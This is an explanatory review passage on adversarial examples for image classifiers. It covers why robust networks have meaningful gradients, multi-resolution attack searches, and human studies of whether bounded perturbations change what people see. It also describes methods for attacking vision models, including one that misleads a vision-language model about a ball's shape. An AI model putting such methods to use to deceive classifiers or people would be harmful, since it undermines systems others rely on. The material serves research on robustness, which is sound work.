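In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same kind of gradients without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image. An explanation of this effect therefore has to cover robustness more generally.

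Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). It assumes that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel arrays. A small change can move an image along this surface, towards another plausible image, or off it, as random noise nearly always does. To first order, a small step u changes the network's output by the product of the gradient and u. So if steps off the surface barely affect the output, the gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface, and following it will produce something more like a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, being largely insensitive to steps off the surface is equivalent to having a gradient that lies almost entirely along it.

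They also suggest why training would produce this pattern. Suppose training adds a penalty for large gradients to the usual loss. The classifier needs some gradient along the surface to distinguish real cats from real dogs. A gradient that points off the surface, where there are no training images, doesn't help with this, so the penalty can remove that part without increasing the usual loss.

The relevant surface may be narrower than the set of natural images. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the background doesn't help predict the label, and an ideal classifier would ignore it. Srinivas and colleagues proved that such a classifier's gradient follows only the part of the image that carries information about the class. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, each with an irrelevant letter "A" added. Even a standard network reacted less to noise on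 the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

For their main tests on CIFAR-10, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to estimate which direction would make each image more typical of its class, then compared that direction with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS. The similarity grew as they strengthened robust training up to a moderate level, then declined, so more robustness doesn't always make the gradient more meaningful. Beyond that level, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the surface, and their accuracy fell sharply.

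Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training makes a deep network ignore changes off the surface. They also acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, which nobody has.

Their account is also hard to reconcile with that of Ilyas and colleagues. If robust training only removed sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images, it should not reduce accuracy. But accuracy does drop at the usual budgets (the table below has an example), which suggests that robust training also removes some features that help with real photographs. Each explanation may account for part of the effect.

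### Does the link run both ways?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have meaningful gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measured their robustness. Their loss adds a term to the usual cross-entropy. For every class, this term penalises the angle between the network's gradient and a target direction that should make the image look more like that class.

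The simplest target directions pointed from the current image towards one example of the class, the average of all its examples or the nearest example. A more refined version took the direction from a diffusion model. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, tested with AutoAttack.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 | Accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
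| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients aligned with the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

This is better evidence than a correlation because Ganz and colleagues deliberately changed the gradients, and the networks became more robust. Strengthening the gradient term increased robustness further and, judging by pictures from attacks with large budgets, made the changes to the images more meaningful. But in a vision transformer, another kind of image network, the three simple target directions left accuracy at about 0.2% at 8/255, while the diffusion version reached 22%. Aligning gradients with a rough idea of the class is evidently not always enough to make a network robust.

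In a later, related finding, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that attackers can generally reconstruct identifiable training faces more successfully from more robust classifiers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), whose multi-resolution defence the previous section described, went further in *Ensemble everything everywhere* and proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They attacked the underlying network with ordinary gradient steps and a budget of up to 128/255. The attack split a pear into two apples by adding a well-placed edge, turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain, and made an elephant green and spiky like a dinosaur. In another image, AutoAttack used a budget of 64/255 to turn parts of a bicycle frame into a snake.

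They also compared three networks by altering a plain grey image, with no ε limit, to increase the probability each network assigned to a chosen class. Their own network produced recognisable pictures, an adversarially trained one produced suggestive patterns, and a standard one produced noise.

Zhang and colleagues' corrected attacks later defeated the defence. This makes the proposal harder to accept, because it shows that large attacks on a network can look meaningful even when small ones usually succeed. The proposal could still hold if the successful small attacks also changed what people see. Fort found that some did, but nobody has shown this for most of them.

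### Exponential misalignment

The evidence so far suggests that robust networks respond to images more like humans do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) found that this resemblance is limited. It studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, rather than gradients near photographs.

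They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence in, say, "cat" passed 90%. The search kept colour values between 0 and 1 but had no ε limit. They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in, using

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance along one direction and D is the number of directions. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if it is spread evenly over all of them.

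Out of a possible 3,072, real CIFAR-10 images of one class scored about 10, while images that a standard network accepted as one class scored about 3,060. The images the network accepts as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, so nearly any image is close to one of them. That would explain why small perturbations are so easy to find. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust scored about 250, far above real images. "Exponential" in the title refers to volume, which typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

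Salvatore and colleagues also checked whether the accepted images vary in the same ways as real ones by measuring the angles between the main directions of variation in the two sets. The match was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

Most samples looked like noise, but a network with 71% accuracy under attack produced some recognisable "horse", "dog" and "deer" samples. Those classes scored 140, 133 and 80 on the measure above. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced nothing recognisable, and its classes scored between about 1,400 and 3,000.

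The finding is compatible with the class-like pictures because the two kinds of study cover different parts of the image space. Tsipras and colleagues started from real photographs, and adversarial training shapes a network's behaviour around such images. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and let the search go as far as necessary. For the classes with the smallest sets, the search typically moved an ℓ2 distance of about 24, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74.

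Starting from a photograph also makes the attack easier, because the photograph already has a plausible background, lighting and outlines. A modest change can then turn one animal into something like another. When the attack starts from noise, the gradient has to supply the entire picture. A robust network reacts little to noise, so following its gradient probably removes little of the noise. The comparison of directions describes the whole set of accepted images, so a few recognisable horses barely affect it.

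### Searches that favour recognisable content

An attacker can get recognisable content even from networks without robust training by changing the search. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this by writing the perturbation as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

P = upscale(P₁) + upscale(P₂) + … + P₂₂₄

Here P₁ is a single colour spread over the whole picture, P₂ has 2 by 2 pixels, and so on up to full resolution. The search adjusts all the layers at once. This changes which images it reaches first, but doesn't add any new ones, because the full-resolution layer alone can represent every possible image.

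Gradients add up over a block of pixels, just as the colour changes did in the previous section. Each value in a 28 by 28 layer controls a block of about 64 pixels in the finished picture. Its gradient is roughly the sum of those pixels' gradients, so it is large only if they mostly have the same sign. The search therefore makes broad, coherent changes much faster than fine, irregular ones.

Random shifts and noise also make fine patterns less likely. At each step, the attacker shifts the image by a small random number of pixels, adds random noise and computes the gradient for the altered copy. A one-pixel shift can reverse the effect of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps. A large shape still mostly overlaps itself after a small shift, so its contributions tend to add up.

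Fort and Lakshminarayanan added these parts one at a time while searching for a picture of the University of Cambridge. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Changing the pixels directly produced pure noise. Adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts as well made the shapes of buildings visible. Including all resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 made the picture fully recognisable. The procedure had no ε limit.

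The comparison shows that the search matters a lot even when the network stays the same. It can't show how much each part contributes alone, because every version kept the previous additions. The results were also judged by eye, using a single written prompt.

The same study produced recognisable pictures by attacking seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers together. It also changed the face in a painting of Isaac Newton into those of Albert Einstein, Queen Elizabeth and Nikola Tesla. These searches, like the Cambridge one, had no stated ε limit.

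Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed the method into an image generator that needs no training of its own. They write the picture as

I = ½ + ½ · tanh( sum of the upscaled layers )

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every colour value can fall almost anywhere between black and white. The standard setup ran for 100 steps, with shifts of up to 56 pixels and 32 randomly altered copies per step. The pictures included volcanic eruptions and winter streets, and their mix of coarse and fine detail was close to that of natural photographs.

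Fort and Whitaker compared three stages. Changing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Random shifts, noise and an average over several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the different resolutions produced a natural-looking image. They report that neither the resolutions nor the random alterations are enough alone. Some of the pictures' polish came from extra text prompts, which encouraged effects such as dramatic lighting and discouraged images with the description written in them.

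Averaging over models helped least. Fort and Whitaker used three CLIP models but found that one was sufficient and that adding the others improved the pictures only marginally. In principle, averaging should remove patterns that fool only one model. But if separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, averaging will not remove patterns that exploit those features. Some CLIP models also worked much worse than others, for no obvious reason.

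By 2026 the method had become a tool for studying what models represent internally. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images. For more than 100 concepts at seven layers, they recorded the model's internal response to a word such as "Jupiter", then searched for an image that produced a similar response at the same layer. The search started from plain grey, and each colour value could again reach almost any level.

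GPT-5 then guessed what each picture showed, with the category as a hint. From the first layer, it recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only the animals. Wybitul and colleagues say the method makes human-recognisable pictures for many concepts, but not reliably.

An attacker could run the same search inside an ε budget, as long as the limit applies to the sum of the layers. If each of 224 layers could change a colour value by 8/255, the total change could reach 1,792/255, about seven times the full range. With the sum limited to 8/255, neighbouring areas of flat grey could differ by at most the usual 16 steps. In the pictures made from scratch by Fort and Whitaker and by Wybitul and colleagues, neighbouring areas could differ by nearly 255 steps.

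## Can a perturbation inside a standard budget change what a small image shows?

A perturbation inside a standard budget can change what a small image shows, but only for a minority of images. The clearest cases are handwritten digits, where the usual budget is large and classes differ by only a few strokes. For CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255, the evidence comes mainly from one study with three human raters. Its figures imply that about 3% of the test images end up showing another class.

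### Erasing and redrawing a stroke

Some images contain only black pixels (0) and white pixels (1), such as a white digit on a black background. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every such image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right about more than one class under attack.

When ε is below 0.5, some of the original image always remains. An attacker who wants to hide a white stroke can at most dim it to 1 − ε and brighten the black around it to ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. A new stroke drawn on untouched black has a contrast of at most ε.

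| Budget | Contrast left in a hidden stroke | Contrast of a new stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two contrasts are equal at ε = 1/3. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, the stroke the attacker tried to hide still stands out slightly more than the new one. At 0.4, the new stroke has twice the contrast of the old one. Real MNIST strokes have grey edges, and people don't read digits by comparing two contrasts, but the calculation suggests that many more digits will change at 0.4 than at 0.3.

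Tramèr and colleagues tested both budgets on people. Their automatic method took a test digit, searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, and moved each pixel towards the second digit by up to ε. To find a close match, it tried rotating each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 pixels, and slanting or resizing it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

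Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Method | Budget | Digits with a new human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alteration | 0 | 0% |
| Automatic | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-made digits fits the contrast calculation. At 0.4 the automatic search clearly missed many possible changes, so its 21% at 0.3 is probably an underestimate too.

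### Networks that keep the old label

If an alteration makes people read a 3 as a 5 but a network still classifies the image as a 3, the usual robustness test counts the network as correct. A classifier could do very well on that test by first rounding every pixel to black or white. On a purely black-and-white image, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5, including one that makes people see a different digit.

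Networks trained to resist alterations made the same kind of mistake. On the digits at 0.3 that people now read differently, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. That adversarially trained network had 92% accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.3 by the usual measure, which keeps the original labels. The certified classifier described earlier kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatic alterations at 0.4 but matched the human labels on only 63. These samples are small, particularly at 0.3, where only about a fifth of the automatic alterations succeeded. Still, training at larger budgets consistently lowered agreement with people, and even networks trained to resist very small changes did worse than an undefended one.

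Tramèr and colleagues explain the conflict with a quantity ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives image x a new class in people's eyes:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people assign x + Δ to a different class }

Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every change to an image up to some radius. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the classifier must be wrong about at least one image inside it. If the radius is smaller, the classifier may still change its answer for larger perturbations that mean nothing to people. A 1 that needs one extra stroke to become a 7 has a smaller ε* than a digit that needs redrawing, so a single budget can be too large for some images and too small for others.

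Ordinary training doesn't correct the problem, because the dataset contains few of the in-between digits that would reveal it. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so some crude features are more useful there than elsewhere. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though presumably a poor one for digits in general, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the training digits brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

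Tramèr and colleagues expect photographs to show the same conflict once networks become robust enough. Their main argument concerns small objects, which a modest ℓ2 budget is enough to hide. Suppose covering an object takes a root-mean-square change of 0.3 per colour value. For an object 20 pixels wide and 20 tall, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 0.3 × √1,200, or about 10. For one 80 by 80, it is about 42.

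The argument doesn't carry over to an ℓ∞ budget, because hiding a small object takes as large a change to each pixel as hiding a big one. For ℓ∞, Tramèr and colleagues rely on examples from other researchers. One comes from a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues, in which perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

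Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the customary budget of 8/255 against their best network, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network still classified 73.71% of them correctly and got the other 2,629 wrong.

Three members of the research team then classified all 2,629 attacked images, and afterwards the unaltered versions. For each image, they picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at their own pace, in batches of 100 over several days. GPT-4 classified the attacked images as a fourth rater.

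An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. Otherwise it was invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues called an invalid image deceptive if the network and a majority of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Deceptive images made up 39% of the invalid images, or about 284. The table counts the rest as ambiguous.

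| Group | Images | Share of the 2,629 | Share of all 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 1,902 | 72.3% | 19.0% |
| Invalid | 727 | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| Invalid and deceptive | about 284 | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Invalid and ambiguous | about 443 | 16.9% | 4.4% |

In the deceptive examples that Bartoldson and colleagues published, the perturbation seemed to add features of birds, deer or dogs. One perturbed image of a horse looked like a dog. In the ambiguous examples, the original object looked warped or disappeared. One rater described part of an object blurring into the background.

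Perturbations used in training may also change what some images show. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker ten-step PGD attack used in training to the same horse image, the result looked like a horse, a dog or something in between. Adversarial training would still teach the network to label the image "horse".

### The human ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. On average, the three raters gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 64%. Adding the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly gives

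(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

The published figure is an upper estimate for this set of images because it assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw. If they misread 5% of those, the estimate would fall to about 87%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which was correct on about 44% of the other 2,629 images.

The estimate also applies only to attacks on this network. AutoAttack was used to find changes that would fool the network, regardless of their effect on people. Attacks on a standard network generally look like noise, for the reasons given in the previous section, so people would probably score higher on them. People could score lower on an attack designed to mislead them.

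Bartoldson and colleagues made a separate prediction that also came out near 90%. They used results from more than 200 training runs to fit a formula for how a network's loss under attack falls as the network gets larger and its training data increases in amount and quality. The formula predicts that the loss levels off at 0.48 with unlimited size and perfect data. Their conversion from loss to accuracy then gives 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%.

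They take this agreement as support for a real limit, since no classifier can reliably recover a label that the image no longer shows. The support is weaker than it looks, because one number is extrapolated far beyond any existing network and the other depends on an optimistic assumption about images that nobody rated. The two numbers could therefore agree partly by coincidence.

### How reliable are the CIFAR-10 figures?

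The same three people classified the original and attacked versions of each CIFAR-10 picture. Every one of them did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions, and the average drop was 25%. People misread some of these tiny, blurry photographs even without an attack, so the comparison with the unaltered images is the best evidence that the perturbations affected people.

The raters' accuracy on the original images works out at 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a difference in percentage points. The validity rule uses only their answers for the attacked version, so a picture that was unreadable from the start can count as invalid. The network's accuracy on unaltered test images was 93.68%, so about 632 of the 2,629 were pictures it misclassified without any attack. Some of the 284 deceptive images could be ones that both the network and the raters would have misread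 without the perturbation, such as a blurry deer that looks like a horse.

Other features of the study lower the count. The validity rule tends to pass images that look like either of two classes. If all four raters could not decide between "cat" and "dog" and each guessed at random, at least two would pick the correct one 69% of the time, and the image would usually pass as valid. One confident correct answer is also enough, even if both other people confidently name another animal. The team also examined only images that the network got wrong. Some of the other 7,371 may also have lost their original content while the network still gave them the old label, as happened with the digits.

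Choosing the images this way also limits what the percentages mean. The 27.7% describes successful attacks on one very robust network, so applying it to perturbed images in general would be a mistake. The 7.3% and 2.8% are shares of the whole test set, calculated as if every unexamined image were valid.

The study used many images but very few participants, who belonged to the team whose hypothesis was under test. They knew the dataset, and they knew the pictures had been attacked because the instructions asked them to "guess the perturbed image". The study included no comparison with random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how much of the drop came from general degradation. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the deceptive images, because it would have to lead people to the same wrong class as the network.

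Perturbations of 8/255 can probably change the apparent category of some CIFAR-10 images. The share of images affected is much less certain, and repeating the study with independent raters could raise or lower the estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the attacked images online as a quiz so that others could check.

The deceptive images also don't show that robust networks see as people do. In about nine out of ten of the network's failures, most raters did not share its wrong answer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using 1,008 pictures made with an image generator. Two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed on each picture, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two answers.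 Each of the four networks tested matched an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85% to 87% of the time.

The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks could match each choice. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These pictures weren't bounded perturbations of photographs, so they don't test the 8/255 result directly, but the results show that adversarial training leaves large differences between how networks and people classify images.

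### Removing invalid images from the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images and leaving those images out of benchmarks. Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test set and raises their network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimated human ceiling rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. It stays below 100% because each person still misread, on average, about 17% of the images that passed as valid.

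Removing these images would make the score a better measure of mistakes that people don't make. But the team identified them only among its own network's failures, so removing them could only raise that network's score. Another network might classify some of the same photographs correctly, and AutoAttack would alter them differently when attacking it. A fair version would need people to judge the attacked images for every network compared, including images on which a network kept its original answer, since that answer may no longer be right.

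Bartoldson and colleagues also suggest changing the attack so that it produces only valid images. This would avoid discarding any images, but the search would need a way to tell when a picture has stopped showing its class. As the first section explained, automatic searches generally have no way to do this.

RobustBench, the main leaderboard, has kept the usual test. In April 2026, it still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, with the original score of 73.71%. The runner-up, a modified version of the same network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%.

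*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Bartoldson co-wrote, cites the human result as evidence that attacks on robust models produce interpretable changes. It adds an example in which an attacker tried to make models that answer questions about pictures identify a football as a cube. The successful attack on a model without robust training looked like noise and left the ball round, while the attack on a highly robust model reshaped the ball into something like a cube. When the prompt to the robust model repeatedly stated that the ball was round, the attack took many more steps and produced a more convincing cube. McDonald and colleagues themselves judged the shapes, so the example illustrates the effect but doesn't measure what other viewers would see.

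Salvatore and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2026 that the perturbations that fool neural networks do not fool humans. This is broadly right for attacks on standard networks, but too strong for highly robust networks if even a modest part of the CIFAR-10 result holds up.

### From house to road

Fort, a co-author of both papers, had earlier shown an audience two images that seemed to fool people and a model in the same way. Fort describes the demonstration in the note that reported the accounting error in the attacks on the multi-resolution defence. Both perturbations stayed within 8/255. One changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain".

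Fort showed both attacked images during a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024, and gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from. According to Fort, the audience overwhelmingly chose "road" for the house and consistently chose "mountain" for the sea.

The result is suggestive at most. It involved only two images, and Fort gives no count of the votes. A short list of answers can also make a weak resemblance look like a clear identification. Someone who would call a blurry picture "a grey strip, perhaps a building" might pick "road" if the list offers nothing closer. Fort reports no control, such as showing the unaltered images to another audience with the same list, so we can't know how many people would have chosen "road" anyway.

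Fort goes further and writes that successful attacks on the defence often affected people in similar ways, but again gives no count. The model's accuracy under attack, reported earlier as above 20%, may be only about half that of the RobustBench leader for CIFAR-100 (42.66%). Other successful attacks on the model may have looked quite different from these two.

### Does mathematics make such changes unavoidable?

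Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that every image classifier, including a person looking at a screen, is sensitive to certain small changes. The theorem doesn't guarantee label changes at 8/255, because it gives no useful limit for the ℓ∞ norm.

The theorem covers every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. It applies to any class that contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, and for any number c > 0, less than a fraction

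2e^(−2c²)

of the images in such a class can keep their label under every perturbation with an ℓp norm of up to

(2 + c√h · n)^(1/p)

for p of 1 or more. The ℓp norm is the general form of the measures used so far. It adds up the absolute changes, each raised to the power p, and takes the pth root of the sum. Setting p = 2 gives the ℓ2 norm, and the result approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows.

The proof treats each possible image as a point and connects two points if the images differ in a single colour value. If a class contains no more than half of the points, adding its neighbours enlarges it rapidly. Most images in the class must therefore be within a limited number of single-value changes of an image outside it.

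For CIFAR-10, n = 32 and h = 3. With c ≈ 1.63, the fraction is 1% and the expression in brackets is about 92. So for at least 99% of the images in any such class, changing 92 of the 3,072 colour values, or 3%, is enough to move the image into another class. Each of those values may have to change a lot, possibly from black to white.

For the ℓ2 norm, Dai and Gifford prove a second bound that takes the 8-bit format into account. With the same numbers, this bound is about 3.7, which is more than seven times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about twice the largest ℓ2 norm that a perturbation of 8/255 can have on a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the budgets that researchers use here either.

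The theorem gives no useful bound for ℓ∞ perturbations. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches 1, the full range from black to white. A budget that large trivially lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

Even with a better constant, no theorem could show that every classifier is fragile on nearly all images at a budget of 8/255, because some classifiers are robust at that budget on most images. One such classifier, though useless, labels an image "dark" if the red value of its top-left pixel is below 128 and "light" otherwise. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can change a "dark" label only if that value is between 120 and 127. For the other 94% of possible "dark" images, no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

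Ordinary photographs are also a tiny fraction of all possible images, so even where the theorem gives a meaningful bound, every CIFAR-10 photograph could belong to the exceptional 1%. Experiments like those by Tramèr et al. and Bartoldson et al. are still needed to test whether people change their answers on real photographs.

Dai and Gifford apply their result to people by assuming that a person would leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled, because they look like static. The labelled images then meet the theorem's condition, so a small change can remove the label from most of them. To illustrate how a small change can carry meaning, they add a line drawing of a parachute to a photograph and to random static, and the parachute is recognisable in both. Such a drawing is small only in that it covers few pixels. A white line one pixel wide across a black CIFAR-10 image changes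 32 of the 1,024 pixels, but it changes each by 255 steps. Within a budget of 8/255, the same line could be at most 8 steps brighter than the black around it.

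## Can bounded perturbations change what people see in full-size photographs?

Perturbations as small as 2/255 can bias people's choices about full-size photographs by about two percentage points. Larger perturbations can make most people report a different animal, but the experiment that showed this used an ℓ2 budget that allows bigger changes than any of the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

### Very short exposures

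In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations mislead people who see a photograph only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, included the experiment in their 2023 study. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, one of which was correct.

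The researchers perturbed each photograph towards the wrong class, with a budget of 32/255, by attacking ten ImageNet networks at once. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation has the same norms but no longer lines up with the object, and it has little effect on networks. Participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

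The perturbation may have made some dogs look like cats, or it may only have made them harder to recognise as dogs. People who can't make out the dog have to guess between two options, and half of their guesses will be "cat". When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the perturbation may have hidden parts of the picture that people needed. The budget was twice the 16/255 that researchers usually allow for transfer attacks.

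### Choosing between two altered copies

In the 2023 study's later experiments, described in the first section, people picked the more cat-like of two altered copies of a photograph, with no time limit. The photographs measured 256 by 256 pixels, and the budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Both copies showed the same subject, such as an omelette, so any consistent preference must have come from the perturbations.

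The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the rate of predicted choices exceeded 50%, averaged over the four budgets.

| The two copies | Participants | Excess over 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed towards the photograph's own class, or away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards an absent class, or with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
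| Perturbed towards one absent class, or towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each version has a weakness. A perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture, which might explain the result in the top row. Flipping the perturbation preserves its strength and general texture, but in a separate test people found the unflipped copies more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues report that distortion did not explain people's choices.

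The version with two absent classes deals with both problems because participants answered two questions about the same pair. In some blocks of trials they picked the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other, scoring 50% overall. The drawback is that the questions are odd, and people may differ in what they take "more cat-like" to mean when neither picture contains a cat.

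The bias grew with the budget. At 2/255, participants in this version made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network not used to create the perturbations made it on 85.3%. If each budget had the same number of trials, participants must have made the predicted choice on an average of about 57% of trials at the three larger budgets, 7 points above the 50% baseline.

The bias varied across photographs in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a few unusual photographs do not seem to explain the result. The researchers also found no evidence that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as textures in a plain sky.

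Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack targeted six highly accurate networks together, and at each step it randomly rotated, resized and shifted the photograph so that the perturbation would still work on different screens and at different viewing distances. The experiments with pictures of Cambridge showed that random shifts favour broad patterns over fine ones, so this procedure may have produced perturbations that people respond to more than they would to ordinary PGD perturbations.

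In a further experiment at 16/255, 396 participants compared copies made with two types of network. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while vision transformers can relate distant parts of it directly. Participants reliably judged the transformers' copies to be more like the target class. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, which tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges (0.16, where 1 is a perfect match). The transformers also relied slightly more on shape when classifying images. This fits the earlier finding that attacks draw whatever features the network uses, and suggests that the effect on people can vary even among networks without adversarial training.

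### Why a bias is not a changed category

These results can occur even if nobody sees a cat in the omelette. Suppose the photograph is 10 units short of looking like a cat, and the perturbation adds 0.05 units. If a viewer's comparison of the two copies has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the viewer will pick the more cat-like copy 52% of the time. Both copies are still almost 10 units short of looking like a cat, and anyone asked what they show would say "an omelette".

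The experiment could detect such a small effect because it collected many answers. Each participant made 96 choices, not counting eight attention checks. If the choices were split equally among the four budgets, the 389 participants made about 9,300 choices at 2/255. With that many coin flips, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by only about half a percentage point, so 52% is unlikely to be chance. But people would also reach 52% if the perturbation decided only 4% of their choices and they guessed on the rest.

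Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify single altered photographs. Participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255, and the researchers concluded that the perturbations did not alter the apparent class. They suggest that a weak bias could still matter in images that millions of people see, and ask whether a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

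### Making people report a different animal

The best evidence that bounded perturbations can change the category people see in full-size photographs comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each trial showed one 224×224 photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, then nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants had no time limit for answering. The researchers measured inattention with simple trials showing a blue circle or triangle, and corrected each person's results for it.

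The perturbations came from running PGD on four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One was a standard model, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some attacks only pushed the network away from the correct animal, while others pushed it toward a particular wrong one.

Untargeted attacks on the standard model had very little effect on people at ℓ2 budgets up to 30. When the researchers attacked the model trained at a budget of 3 instead, about 90% of answers at ℓ2 = 30 no longer named the original animal. Both attacks had the same budget, so the size of the change can't explain this difference. The researchers also estimated that people can still recognise objects under random noise of this strength.

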